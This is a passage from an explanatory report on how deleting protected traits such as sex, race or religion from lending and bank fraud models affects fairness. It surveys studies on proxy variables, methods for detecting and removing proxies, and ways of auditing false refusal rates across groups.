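Deleting sex narrowed the gap in refusal rates from 26 points to 11, partly because the model refused more of the safer group. A regulator who wanted similar refusal rates would call that a success, but the change made the model less fair if fairness means fewer wrong refusals.

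When Andreeva and Matuszyk removed sex from their model, some of its weight shifted to correlated inputs, as expected from the formula for omitted variables. Working in a typically female profession lowered an applicant's predicted risk in both models, and its weight was about 20% greater in the model without sex. When they also removed the inputs correlated with sex, accuracy fell significantly.

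Something similar could happen when a bank screens applicants for new accounts. Recent immigrants, for example, have short credit histories for an innocent reason. If they are more honest than other applicants with short histories, a model that cannot identify them will refuse too many of them. A lender can ask for payslips in a doubtful case, but a card issuer has only milliseconds to decide whether to approve a payment.

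The result applies less well to stolen cards. A lender knows the sex of the person who will or won't repay, whereas a bank checking a payment on a stolen card knows the sex of the victim and nothing about the thief. Thieves also adapt, so if a model approved payments on women's cards more readily, they would prefer to buy women's card details and the advantage would shrink.

### One ban that helped one group and hurt another

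In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited a US online lender whose software approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. They had data on 79,251 loans from 2019, including every input to the lender's risk model. The lender could not ask applicants about race or sex, so the audit used estimates based on names and addresses.

The lender withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same inputs, which excluded race and sex. The substitute underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. The lender's profits fit the same pattern, with Black borrowers getting cheap loans relative to their risk and women getting expensive ones. It earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and 9.1% on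 loans to women, compared with 8.3% on loans to men.

Giving the model race and sex corrected both errors. It would also have lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised it for women by 1.5 points. The ban on using these traits therefore helped Black applicants get loans and made it harder for women. Accuracy barely changed (the AUC was 0.665 without the traits and 0.667 with them), so checking the model's overall performance would not have revealed either effect.

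Researchers have found errors in the same directions in ordinary US credit scores, though Coots and colleagues could not establish the cause. One possible cause is that borrowers with similar incomes differ in whether relatives can help them through a bad month, a difference that no lawful input captures.

The case for leaving such an error alone is stronger for payments than for loans. A borrower who can't repay a loan may end up worse off for getting it, whereas an honest customer gains whenever a payment goes through. In both cases, though, refusals leave a gap in the records, because a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and a bank seldom learns whether a declined £80 order was honest unless the cardholder confirms it. That gap is why the audit could test the lender's prices more thoroughly than its refusals.

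### When the training data contain old refusals

In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) used data that mostly record lenders' decisions rather than borrowers' repayments. She trained models on 2,000 mortgage applicants from Boston, with more than 40 inputs for each, and applied them to another 2,000. The dataset does not show who later defaulted, so she simulated defaults by modelling the lenders' refusals and scaling the results to match published default rates.

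Her simulations are therefore poor evidence about who repays, but they resemble the case of a bank that trains a fraud model on its own past refusals. Economists at the Federal Reserve made the Boston data well known by using them to show that lenders had refused Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants with similar finances.

The model without race still gave minority applicants higher risk scores. When Gillis also removed the ten inputs most correlated with race, the gap between the typical white and minority scores shrank but did not close. It shrank partly because a model with fewer inputs gives everyone more similar scores. The remaining inputs also predicted other legally protected traits, with an AUC of 0.84 for whether an applicant was older than the local median and 0.90 for marital status. Standard mortgage data even identified Black applicants better than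 their zip codes did, although zip code is the textbook proxy for race in the United States.

Talia Gillis uses the term "input fallacy" for the belief that controlling what goes into a model will make its decisions fair, and she wants regulators to test the results instead. One of her arguments is that the same input can mean different things for different groups. If colleges have unfairly rejected able minority applicants, then lacking a degree is weaker evidence of low ability for a minority borrower than for a white borrower, and only a model that uses race as an input can allow for this. In her invented example, adding race brought the two groups' predicted risks closer together.

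Her results are strong evidence against a rule that forbids a trait and a few obvious proxies. They are weaker evidence against removing proxies altogether, since deleting the ten correlates did reduce the gap. An experiment by Ceccon and colleagues shows that the effect of a deletion depends partly on how well the remaining inputs predict the trait. They altered training records so that some deserving members of a disadvantaged group appeared undeserving, as a wrongly refused customer may in a bank's fraud file. The models never received the trait itself. The table gives the difference between the two groups in the share of deserving people whom the model classified as deserving.

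| What the model predicted, and the deleted trait | How well other inputs revealed the trait (AUC) | Gap with original records | Gap with 20% altered | Gap with all altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income (sex) | 0.93 | 8 points | 21 points | 55 points |
| Good credit (age) | 0.79 | 7 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Employment (ethnicity) | 0.68 | 5 points | 5 points | 9 points |

In the income data, altering a fifth of the deserving women's records nearly tripled the gap. Altering the same share had no visible effect in the employment data, where the other inputs only weakly predict ethnicity. Removing the inputs that best predicted the trait, one at a time, also weakened the effect of the altered records. The credit dataset is small, and only its 25-point gap differs reliably from the original 7 points.

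This is good evidence for banning proxies along with the trait when a bank's records are biased. When the records are accurate, the same deletion can have the effect it had on the women who applied for car loans. A legislator would therefore want to know how a bank's fraud labels were produced before deciding how much data the bank must delete.

### Employers and insurers

"Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on job application forms. Supporters often present them as a way to reduce unemployment among Black men, who are disproportionately likely to have records. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 fictitious online applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. The applicants were young men with distinctively Black or white names, and some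 had a felony conviction. At employers that removed the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more after it.

Agan and Starr believe that employers who could no longer see an applicant's criminal record guessed it from his race, and in doing so exaggerated the real difference in conviction rates between races. If they are right, banning one input led employers to rely more on race, which another law already forbade them to use in hiring.

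Other evidence on ban-the-box laws is less discouraging. Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Do ban-the-box policies increase racial discrimination in hiring?* summarises the early research as showing that the laws helped people with criminal records but encouraged racial stereotyping. The National Employment Law Project published a critique of these studies. Findings on actual employment are mixed. According to the Washington Examiner's *Study*, the economists Shoag and Veuger concluded that the laws helped low-skilled Black workers and probably harmed women, while Jennifer Doleac found that Black and Hispanic men without degrees became less likely to have a job. The employment figures also measure something different from the field experiment, because a callback is only the first step towards a job.

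The experiment is most relevant to the analysts who review sanctions matches and money-laundering alerts, because they can see names and form their own impressions. It also shows the danger of deleting information that clears people. Once the question about criminal records was gone, a Black applicant without a record could no longer show this on the form. Similarly, if a rule against considering religion made a bank delete the fact that a payee is a mosque registered as a charity, an analyst would see only an unfamiliar organisation with an Arabic name that receives many small payments.

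EU law banned insurers from charging men and women different premiums unless accurate data justified the difference. In March 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer group Test-Achats, the EU's Court of Justice struck out that exception for new policies from December 2012. Insurers warned that women, who are safer drivers, would pay more for motor cover. But Andreeva and Matuszyk cite a 2015 study by McDonald which found that men and women still paid different premiums after the ruling, because insurers could lawfully use correlated inputs such as profession. For example, an insurer that charges midwives less than builders will mostly be charging women less than men, even if it doesn't collect data on sex.

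The ban did secure equal insurance prices for male and female midwives with otherwise matching details. A ban on using religion could likewise secure equal treatment for a Muslim and a Christian bank customer with identical payments, but their payments are seldom identical. The insurance result also concerns prices, and a customer who is charged more still gets some cover, while a refused payment does not go through at all.

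### When software replaced people

Economists distinguish *taste-based discrimination*, which comes from prejudice, from *statistical discrimination*, which uses group membership to estimate risk. Morse and Pence (2020), in *Technological Innovation and Discrimination in Household Finance*, conclude that replacing human discretion with algorithms reduces taste-based discrimination, but warn that the complexity and opacity of algorithms can make statistical discrimination easier.

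The US Paycheck Protection Program is a good test of the first claim. During the pandemic, the government guaranteed loans to small businesses. Private lenders bore no credit risk, but they still chose whom to serve. Sabrina Howell and colleagues found that Black-owned businesses got these loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in places with more racial prejudice. When conventional banks automated their processing, they lent more to Black-owned businesses.

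Removing prejudice was only part of the explanation. Automation also made small loans cheap enough to be worth processing, and Black-owned businesses tended to need small loans. This may be the more useful finding for payment refusals, because cheaper checks could let banks keep open some of the money transmitters' and charities' accounts they now close as unprofitable. Faster processing also has a drawback, since other economists found that suspicious loans were much more common at online lenders. Howell and colleagues concluded that differences in fraud could not fully explain their result.

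The evidence from mortgages is more mixed. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019) studied US loans for which government-sponsored companies price the risk of default, which leaves lenders little lawful reason to charge similar borrowers different rates. Lenders charged Latino and Black borrowers an extra 0.079 percentage points on loans to buy a home and 0.036 points on refinancing, at a total cost of $765 million a year. Online lenders also charged these borrowers more, but the difference was over a third smaller, and they did not discriminate in deciding whom to reject. They may have used algorithms that set higher rates for people who were unlikely to shop around. The finding on rejections is more relevant to card payments, because a declined payment has no interest rate to raise.

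These studies compared software with people, but studies comparing newer software with older software have had conflicting results. Kelley and colleagues found that machine-learning models discriminated less against women than traditional statistical models did. Andreeva and Matuszyk cite research by Fuster and others in which more advanced models increased disparities. A more accurate model separates people more sharply by risk, which helps a group whose risk the old model overestimated and hurts a group whose risk it underestimated.

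### Where payment refusals fit

Three conditions explain most of the differences between these results: how well the remaining inputs reveal the trait, whether the trait carries information about risk that the other inputs miss, and whether past refusals shaped the training data. The table gives a rough judgement of how each condition applies to three kinds of payment system.

| | Stolen-card scores | Fraud checks on new accounts | Money-laundering alerts |
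|---|---|---|---|
| Do the other inputs reveal the trait? | Often, through merchants and the timing of payments | Partly, through names, addresses and documents | Probably very well, through names, relatives and countries |
| Could the trait add information about risk? | Little about the thief, perhaps something about which customers thieves target | Yes, in either direction | Hard to know, because few alerts lead to a proven crime |
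| Where do the training labels come from? | Mainly cardholders' reports of fraud | Later losses, sometimes mixed with staff's past refusals | Largely analysts' past decisions |

Deleting a trait from a model's inputs is likely to achieve least in money-laundering monitoring. A model trained on analysts' decisions would copy any bias against customers with Muslim names, and it could still identify those customers in many ways from the remaining data. A rule for these systems would have to cover the decisions used as training labels as well as the inputs.

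Stolen-card scores have better labels because a cardholder who reports a fraud usually knows she did not make the payment. Deleting a forbidden trait from these scores would probably reduce their accuracy only slightly and change few refusals. The effect is hardest to predict for new accounts, where a trait such as nationality may be linked to real differences in risk. A bank that deletes it could refuse either more or fewer honest members of the group.

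Any such result would also go out of date faster than the lending studies did. Few borrowers change their habits to defeat a credit score, but fraudsters change theirs as soon as a method stops working, and banks retrain their models in response. A harmless input may become a useful proxy within a few months, so a bank would have to repeat the comparison whenever it retrained the model.

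## Testing inputs for proxies and altering them

A bank that retrains its fraud model every few months needs a routine for finding proxies, and an outside inspector should be able to repeat it. A full routine has five steps:

1. Obtain trait labels for a sample of customers, or estimate them.
2. Test how strongly each input reveals the trait.
3. Test how strongly the inputs reveal it together, and whether the model's internal variables do.
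4. Test whether refusals depend on the proxies.
5. Choose a remedy and run the tests again.

US lenders have done parts of this for decades because credit law exposes them to lawsuits and inspections. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews about this work with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors, none from a small lender. Many institutions sort inputs into green, yellow and red lists. Green inputs have a clear link to repayment, yellow ones need more analysis, and models may not use red ones. Reviewers also look for inputs that correlate strongly with a forbidden trait, but they told the researchers that regulators had never said what level of correlation is too high.

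### Getting the labels

Nobody can tell whether a grocer's customers mostly belong to a religious minority without knowing the religion of at least some of them. The best labels come from customers who state their own race or religion, but banks seldom ask. US lenders usually estimate race from surname and address, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding.

Suppose that 40% of Americans with a certain surname are Hispanic, and that Hispanic Americans are five times as likely as other Americans to live in a certain neighbourhood. The surname alone gives odds of 40 to 60 that a person is Hispanic. The address multiplies those odds by five, to 200 to 60, so someone with both has a 77% chance of being Hispanic. The method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group. It works poorly for people who took a spouse's name and for groups that share surnames, as many Black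 and white Americans do.

Testing inputs for proxies also depends on census tables that don't exist for most traits. Black and colleagues found that lenders had no established way to estimate disability or national origin. The US census does not ask about religion, but the census of England and Wales does, and its results show the religious make-up of each neighbourhood but not of each surname.

Estimated labels make proxies look weaker than they are. Let *p* be the true share of members among customers with some habit, *m* the average estimate for people who really are members, and *n* the average estimate for people who aren't. Using the estimates, the bank will observe a share of

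*pm* + (1 − *p*)*n*.

In the earlier example of two shopping habits, a religious minority made up 10% of customers but 96% of those with both habits. If the estimates average 0.7 for members and 0.033 for others, the bank will see 67% instead of 96%.

Sharma, whose paper gives this formula, corrects for the error by lowering the threshold at which an input counts as a proxy. The correction assumes that the estimator's mistakes are unrelated to the input under test. This is false for a postcode, which is part of the estimate, and probably false for a grocer whose customers mostly live nearby, since their address would raise the estimated chance of membership for all of them. To find *m* and *n*, a bank still has to check its estimates against some customers whose religion it knows.

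### Testing one input at a time

Sharma's test looks for any value or range of values that concentrates members of a group. Let π be the group's base rate, and let *B* be the strength of evidence that the bank chooses, meaning how many times as common a value must be among members as among everyone else. The test flags an input if the share of members reaches

*T* = *B*π / (1 − π + *B*π)

for any value or range. A numerical input, such as the amount of a payment, first has to be cut into ranges, for example ten with equal numbers of customers.

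With a base rate of 10% and *B* = 19, *T* is 1.9/2.8, or 68%. Habit A (shopping at a certain grocer) has a strength of 12 and a member share of 57%, and habit B (a monthly transfer to a particular country) has a strength of 17.5 and a member share of 66%. Both inputs pass, although their combined strength is 210. If the bank uses the estimated labels above without correcting the threshold, even a combined "both habits" input would pass, at 67%. It would fail at the corrected threshold of 49%.

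The test is better than a correlation at finding inputs that reveal group membership for only a small share of people. In one of Sharma's simulations, the group was concentrated in a narrow band in the middle of an input's range and made up about 91% of that band, but the input's overall correlation with membership was only 0.02. Similarly, in a standard set of US census records, 98% of the 86 people born in Vietnam were in the Asian and Pacific Islander category. But a common measure of association ranked birth in the United States as more informative about that category, because it applied to far more people.

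Because *T* depends on the base rate, the same *B* sets a much higher threshold for a large group than for a small one. White people made up 85% of those records, so the test would flag an input only if at least 99% of the people who had it were white. For a religious group that made up one customer in a thousand, *T* would be about 2%. The test could then flag a habit even if about 98% of the people who had it were outside the group, and a bank that dropped it might lose a useful fraud signal while protecting very few members.

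The choice of *B* matters at least as much as the formula. Sharma used 19 for the census records and 3 in another experiment, where the test flagged educational attainment with a strength of 3.2. With a *B* of 19, that input would have passed easily. Sharma suggests that lenders could use inputs they already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points, but a lender could then pick a *B* that lets most of its existing inputs pass. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. This doesn't make the formula wrong, but it is a reason for someone other than the lender to choose *B*. A law article, *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, proposes that lawmakers develop caps on "permissible proxy power" as they learn more about what particular inputs reveal.

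### Testing the inputs together

Sharma acknowledges that inputs that each pass on their own can still reveal a trait together. Testing every combination is impractical, since a fraud model with 500 inputs has 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million sets of three. The practical alternative is to train a second model to predict the trait from all the inputs, then test it on customers who were not in its training data.

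Ceccon and colleagues did this for eight combinations of dataset and trait. The second model's AUC ranged from 0.68 for ethnicity in employment records to 0.998 for sex in chest X-rays. In the two-habit example, habit A alone gives an AUC of 0.78, habit B alone gives 0.83, and the two together give 0.92.

AUC is an average, so it can hide a small group of customers whose membership is obvious. A bank can find such a group by running Sharma's test on the second model's output, as if it were another input. In the example, the customers with the highest output are those with both habits, and 96% of them are members, so the test flags them.

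With enough inputs, though, this test will detect almost any trait. A supervisor who banned every model whose inputs jointly revealed religion would ban most fraud models, including ones that treat members of a religion the same as non-members. The bank should therefore also train a predictor on the main model's internal variables, as Trustly did with its bank-account embeddings. In a neural network, the internal variables are the numbers that the last layers pass to the final score. In a model made of decision trees, they are the branches each customer follows.

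Suppose the inputs predict religion with an AUC of 0.92. If the fraud model's internal variables predict it with an AUC of only 0.55, the model has probably discarded most of the information about religion. If their AUC is 0.90, the model has kept that information, perhaps for no reason connected with fraud. Even a network with random weights preserves much of the information in its inputs, so the bank should run the same predictor on an untrained copy of its model. An AUC well above the untrained copy's suggests that training concentrated the information. This check is especially useful for foundation models like Nubank's or Revolut's, because a list of their inputs reveals little about what they have learned.

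### Testing whether refusals depend on the proxy

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) proposed an early test in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*. They break a model into its intermediate calculations, such as a branch of a decision tree that checks whether a customer has both habits. For each calculation, they measure its *association* with the trait, on a scale from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. They measure its *influence* by replacing one person's result with that of another person chosen at random and counting how often the decision changes. A calculation with high association and influence is a *proxy use*, and a human reviewer decides whether it is acceptable.

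The test can find proxies that comparing refusal rates would miss. A bank might favour applicants from mostly white areas but also offer loans to people elsewhere who are unlikely to accept them. The approval figures could then look balanced even though one step of the calculation still sorted applicants by race.

Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict high income without using sex. Its first branch tested family relationship, whose possible values included "husband" and "wife". In a tree trained on a small Japanese credit dataset, the first branch tested whether the applicant was unemployed. Unemployment was weakly associated with sex, and a lender could reasonably defend considering it.

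The influence measure can understate a proxy's effect on a small group. Suppose a fraud model refuses anyone who has both habits and is using a new phone, and that one customer in ten has a new phone regardless of religion. The model refuses 4.2% of members and 0.02% of others, a ratio of 210 to 1. But swapping the "both habits" result between random pairs of customers changes only 0.8% of decisions, because few people have both habits. The association with religion is also modest, at 0.24, because most members lack at least one of the habits. A bank that flagged a proxy only when both measures were high would therefore pass this model. Counting changed decisions among members alone would show the effect much more clearly.

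The test also requires access to the model's code, trait labels and an honest bank. A bank that wanted to hide a proxy could rearrange the calculation. Datta and colleagues accepted that their program would miss cases where a large number of weak proxies act together, and they left deep-learning models to future work. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, a later paper by Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, extended the idea to models that add up weighted inputs. The extended version is better suited to proxies that act together, because part of a weighted sum can combine several inputs.

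An input's influence on decisions doesn't show whether it is a proxy or a legitimate signal. If the monthly transfer goes to a country where many scams originate, swapping it will change decisions whatever the sender's religion. One way to tell the two apart is to retrain an experimental copy of the model with the trait as an added input and see how the weight on the suspect input changes. In the earlier example, the weight on the grocer fell from 5.3 points to zero once the model had the trait, so the grocer had no connection with risk apart from the trait. If the weight on the transfer fell from 6 points to 4, most of its effect would be legitimate, or at least not explained by religion.

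This resembles a definition from Federal Reserve economists, under which an input is a proxy only if it is linked to the outcome entirely through the trait. Sharma considers that definition inadequate for screening inputs because whether an input counts as a proxy depends on what the model predicts. This is an advantage when judging refusals, because the grocer might be a proxy in a fraud model and irrelevant in a money-laundering model, and the bank needs to know which.

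### Removing or adjusting an input

The simplest remedy is to drop the input. Most of the lenders' staff whom Black and colleagues interviewed said their main method was "drop-one" analysis, in which they remove one input, retrain the model, see whether the gap between groups shrinks, then put the input back and try the next. One engineer called it an old method that no longer works.

Removing inputs one at a time can miss joint proxies. Dropping the grocer lowers the AUC for religion only from 0.92 to 0.83, because the transfer alone still reveals most of what the two inputs revealed together. In a model with hundreds of overlapping inputs, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, so each will appear harmless. Removing the best predictors of the trait one after another without putting them back, as Ceccon and colleagues did, works better but can greatly reduce accuracy.

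Sharma proposes adjusting an input as a compromise between keeping and dropping it. A lender could cap the recorded length of a customer's credit history at, say, 15 years, so that it no longer identified older people but still distinguished new borrowers from established ones. Sharma automates this with a second model that calculates a correction for each person from the other inputs. Training rewards this model for lowering the highest concentration of group members and penalises it for large corrections. The trait labels are needed only during training.

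In the main experiment on real data, a model predicted which Californians earned more than $50,000. Among people without a high-school diploma, at least 29% belonged to the census category "some other race", compared with 12% of the whole sample. Dropping education as an input reduced the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One version of the adjustment lowered the 29% to 16% while keeping about three-quarters of the accuracy that education added. Adding enough random noise to achieve the same reduction eliminated all of that added accuracy.

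Adjusting an input does little to protect against a joint proxy. The adjustment relies on other inputs that together reveal the group, and those inputs stay in the model. In the two-habit example, both inputs passed the single-input test, so a bank following Sharma's procedure would have adjusted neither.

### Training with the trait, then averaging it out

A less obvious remedy is to give the model the trait during training. Pope and Sydnor proposed this in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011) for cases where people object to inputs such as zip codes because they correlate with race. They tested it on a US system that identifies unemployed workers who may need help finding a job. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues describe a general version for insurers in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022).

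Write μ(*x*, *d*) for the risk that a model predicts for someone with inputs *x* and trait *d*. A model without the trait in effect predicts

μ(*x*) = Σ μ(*x*, *d*) × P(*d* | *x*),

where the sum runs over the possible values of the trait and P(*d* | *x*) is the share of people with trait *d* among those with the same inputs. The proxy effect comes from this share, which rises to 96% for customers with both habits. The averaging method replaces it with the trait's share among all customers:

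μ\*(*x*) = Σ μ(*x*, *d*) × P(*d*).

The calculation now gives everyone the same chance of membership, 10% in the example, whatever their shopping habits. In a model that adds up weighted inputs, this changes the weight on *x* from β + γδ back to β, its own connection with risk. The next table shows the extra points customers would receive if membership added 10 points and neither habit had its own connection with risk.

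| Customer's habits | Trait deleted | Trait and grocer deleted | Trained with the trait, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both grocer and transfer | 9.6 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| Grocer only | 2.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Transfer only | 4.5 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Average gap between members and others | 5.4 | 4.1 | 0 |

The averaged model loses nothing of value if the 10 points come from analysts' prejudice, but if they reflect real losses, the bank gives up a true signal and will let through more fraud. Averaging can also hurt a group that is safer than average. In the European car loans described earlier, working in a typically female profession lowered applicants' risk scores partly because women repaid more often. Averaging would remove the part of that benefit that came from sex.

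The method cannot remove prejudice against the input itself. If analysts refused everyone who donated to a mosque, whatever the donor's own religion, the model would give the donation itself weight as a sign of risk, and averaging would not change that weight.

Separating the effect of religion from the effect of the habits is also statistically difficult where the proxy is strongest, because the model has to compare members and non-members who have the same habits. Only 18 of the example's 9,000 non-members have both habits. With fraud rates of one in a thousand, those 18 people will probably include no fraud, and the model's prediction for them will be little better than a guess. Lindholm and colleagues note that their method does not correct errors from thin data on a subgroup.

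Pope and Sydnor report that their method keeps more predictive accuracy than a ban on the contentious inputs would. Lindholm and colleagues tested their network on 100,000 simulated health-insurance customers, with smoking as a proxy for sex because 80% of the smokers were women. The network's error was 0.28, compared with 0.22 for an ordinary neural network and 0.52 for a tree-based model. These figures measure the predictions before averaging, so they do not show how much accuracy averaging itself loses. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) points out that when the trait adds nothing to the prediction, the averaged price equals the price from simply leaving the trait out, so averaging loses no accuracy.

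A newer alternative, *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026), changes the probabilities used in the calculation until the price no longer responds to the trait. In its example, the price for the riskiest customers rose above the accurate price for either sex. A bank that applied this method to fraud scores would have to check whether it was refusing a larger number of honest customers at the top of the scale.

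### Training against a trait predictor

In *adversarial* training, two models work against each other. One scores payments for fraud while the other tries to guess the customer's trait from the score or from the first model's internal variables. The fraud model learns to minimise

fraud error − λ × the trait predictor's error,

so it does better when it catches fraud and when the other model guesses badly. A larger λ hides the trait more thoroughly and usually costs more accuracy.

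The approach handles joint proxies without anyone listing them, which makes it attractive for foundation models. One engineer told Black and colleagues that it had done far more than drop-one analysis at a lender, but gave no figure for accuracy. Its main weakness is that the result depends on the quality of the trait predictor used in training. A fraud model that hides the trait from a simple predictor may not hide it from a better one, so an inspector should train a new predictor instead of accepting the bank's. If groups really differ in fraud risk, hiding the trait completely also distorts some scores, much as averaging does.

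Some lenders change the whole model without using traits in training. They build thousands of versions with different inputs and settings, then measure the gaps between groups and choose the fairest version that performs within 1% or 2% of the best. Other lenders tolerate no loss of performance. A vendor complained to Black and colleagues about modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Another pointed out that companies let a model's performance drift by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. A bank that accepts that much drift has a poor argument for refusing a smaller loss from removing a proxy.

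### The labels that the remedies need

A bank can find the field "place of worship" by reading its list of inputs, and then drop it. Almost all the other methods in this section require the bank to know the trait it must not use, for at least some customers. A law that bans religion from the bank's systems may leave a biased model in use because nobody can measure the bias.

Many lenders believe that using race anywhere in a model's development could count as disparate treatment, so they avoid averaging and adversarial training even though the finished model would never receive race as an input. Some keep race data away from the people who build the models. One engineer described being told to change a model without being allowed to see the analysis of its problems. Another institution limited how many times modellers could run an automatic bias estimator, for fear that repeated runs would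 indirectly reveal customers' race. Black and colleagues also found that because regulators accepted estimates of race based on surnames and addresses, lenders had a reason not to ask customers directly.

In their law review article *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) suggested requiring companies to collect and disclose trait data, and to use models that isolate the predictive power of inputs nobody objects to. A bank may not need trait data for every customer. Lindholm and colleagues designed their network to learn from a portfolio in which only some customers' traits are known, and it did much better than a network trained only on those customers. A bank could ask a few thousand volunteers about their religion and have a separate team or an outside company hold the answers. But volunteers may differ from other customers,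 and people who fear that the bank is biased against them are perhaps the least likely to volunteer.

A drafter can reduce the problem by banning the use of the trait in decisions but allowing it in tests. This does not settle whether the bank may legally hold the data.

### How the tests go wrong

If a group makes up one in a thousand customers, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten of its members. Six of them might share a habit, but that is far too few to test reliably whether the habit is a proxy for the group. Sharma recommends using the lower end of the plausible range for a group's share instead of the raw figure. Sharma also left out countries of birth with fewer than 30 people. These measures prevent false alarms but give the smallest minorities the least protection. A bank can help by seeking out extra volunteers from those groups.

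Testing 500 inputs, each split into ten ranges, across six groups requires 30,000 comparisons. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there could be about 1,500 false alarms. The bank should retest any flagged input on new customers, because chance results seldom recur. It should also record every model version it tests, because if a team tries 200 versions and reports only the one that passes, that version may have passed by luck.

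Changing a model to help one group can hurt another, and US credit law protects several traits, so there are many groups to check. Black and colleagues found that lenders often test only for race and sex, partly because this has satisfied regulators.

**Changing fraud.** If criminals start testing stolen cards with £5 donations to charities, the model will learn to treat small donations as a sign of fraud, and within weeks it may be refusing honest people's donations to their mosque. Donations to a mosque reveal as much about religion as they did before the attack, so the single-input test would give the same result. Only the test of whether refusals depend on the input would show the change. A bank might therefore screen its inputs once a year, but it needs to check its refusals after every retraining.

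**Traits without labels.** Banks do not know how their customers vote, and British electoral registers do not record this. Many US states record party registration, but plenty of voters register with no party. A bank could label people by their political donations, but donors are unusual, and the label would come from the same payments the bank wants to test.

The bank can test a named input without labels. It can take the records of several thousand honest customers, add a £20 political party donation to each, and count how many payments the model would now refuse. Repeating this with different parties, and with an animal charity for comparison, would show whether the model reacts to the politics or just to a donation. This test would not detect a model that infers the same politics from a newspaper subscription, a postcode and a favourite pub.

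## Auditing who is refused

An auditor can catch unfair treatment by comparing how often a fraud model refuses honest payments from different groups, even if the model passes every test of its inputs. For example, an auditor could find that a bank refuses honest payments from Labour voters twice as often as those from Conservatives, without knowing which inputs caused the gap.

The auditor first defines the population and the type of refusal. She then chooses a measure, gathers the evidence, judges the gap between groups and asks whether a less harmful model would serve the same purpose. Gathering the evidence is the hardest part, because a bank seldom learns whether a payment it refused was legitimate.

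### What to count

The auditor should pick one type of refusal, such as online debit-card payments that the issuer declined for suspected fraud between January and March. Card declines, sanctions holds and account closures have different causes, and if the audit combined them, a bank could hide unfair closures of one group's accounts among millions of fair card decisions. The auditor should count only the first attempt at each payment, because a customer who tries a declined card four times would otherwise produce four refusals.

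Earlier checks also affect the count. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), a research agenda, gives the example of a web shop that updates its login check. The payment model then receives a different mix of customers, although the model itself is unchanged. If the new check locks out many honest immigrants, the payment model's record on immigrants may improve.

The false refusal rate, the share of a group's honest payments that the bank refuses, measures the harm most directly. The overall refusal rate is easier to calculate but includes refusals of both honest and fraudulent payments. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025), which simulates online card payments from different continents, argues that fairness measures for fraud detection must allow for different base rates of fraud. If thieves steal more cards from one group, the bank will refuse more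 payments on that group's cards even if it rarely refuses the honest cardholders.

Auditors often compare people in similar circumstances. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (2026) sorted mortgage applicants into five clusters with similar finances. In one cluster, lenders denied 44.8% of Black applicants and 20.3% of white applicants. The financial measures used to form the clusters cannot explain that gap by themselves, but another factor, such as credit history, might.

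A payment audit could match customers on the amount and on whether the phone is new. Matching on the destination country as well would compare Muslims who send money to Pakistan with the few non-Muslims who do. If the model penalises everyone who sends money there, this comparison would not show the penalty, even though it falls mainly on Muslims. The auditor should publish the gap in refusal rates both with and without such adjustments.

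### Why the measures conflict

Suppose two groups each make 10,000 payments, and fraud is twice as common on group A's cards as on group B's. In both groups, the model catches 80% of the fraud, and one in five payments it refuses is fraudulent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 200 (2%) | 100 (1%) |
| Frauds refused | 160 | 80 |
| Honest payments refused | 640 | 320 |
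| Share of refusals that were correct | 20% | 20% |
| False refusal rate | 640 of 9,800, or 6.5% | 320 of 9,900, or 3.2% |

An honest customer in group A is twice as likely to have a payment refused, although the model performs equally well for both groups on the other two measures. To see why, write *b* for the group's base rate of fraud, *c* for the share of fraud that the model catches and *v* for the share of refusals that are correct. The model catches *cb* frauds per payment, and each correct refusal comes with (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones, which is four in this example. Dividing by the honest share of payments gives the false refusal rate:

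*f* = *c* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*.

If *b* differs between two groups, then *c*, *v* and *f* cannot all be the same for both, unless the model catches no fraud or never refuses an honest payment. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017, during a dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely US defendants are to reoffend.

The bank would need a better model to cut group A's false refusal rate to 3.2% and still catch 80% of the fraud, because about a third of its refusals in group A would then have to be correct. If that share stayed at one in five, the bank would catch only 40% of group A's fraud at the same false refusal rate. Raising group A's threshold would probably give a result between these two, with fewer false refusals and more missed fraud.

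Each measure has a reasonable defence. A bank can argue that refusals should be equally well founded whoever the customer is, which means equal *v*. Cardholders want equal protection from thieves, which means equal *c*. Honest customers want an equal chance of having their payments accepted, which means equal *f*. For a law against unfair refusals, *f* is the best main measure, because honest people in group A are not responsible for thieves targeting their cards. But an auditor should publish all three, since missed fraud in group A also harms that group's cardholders. If a law forbids "unfair differences" without naming a measure, each bank can report whichever one makes it look best.

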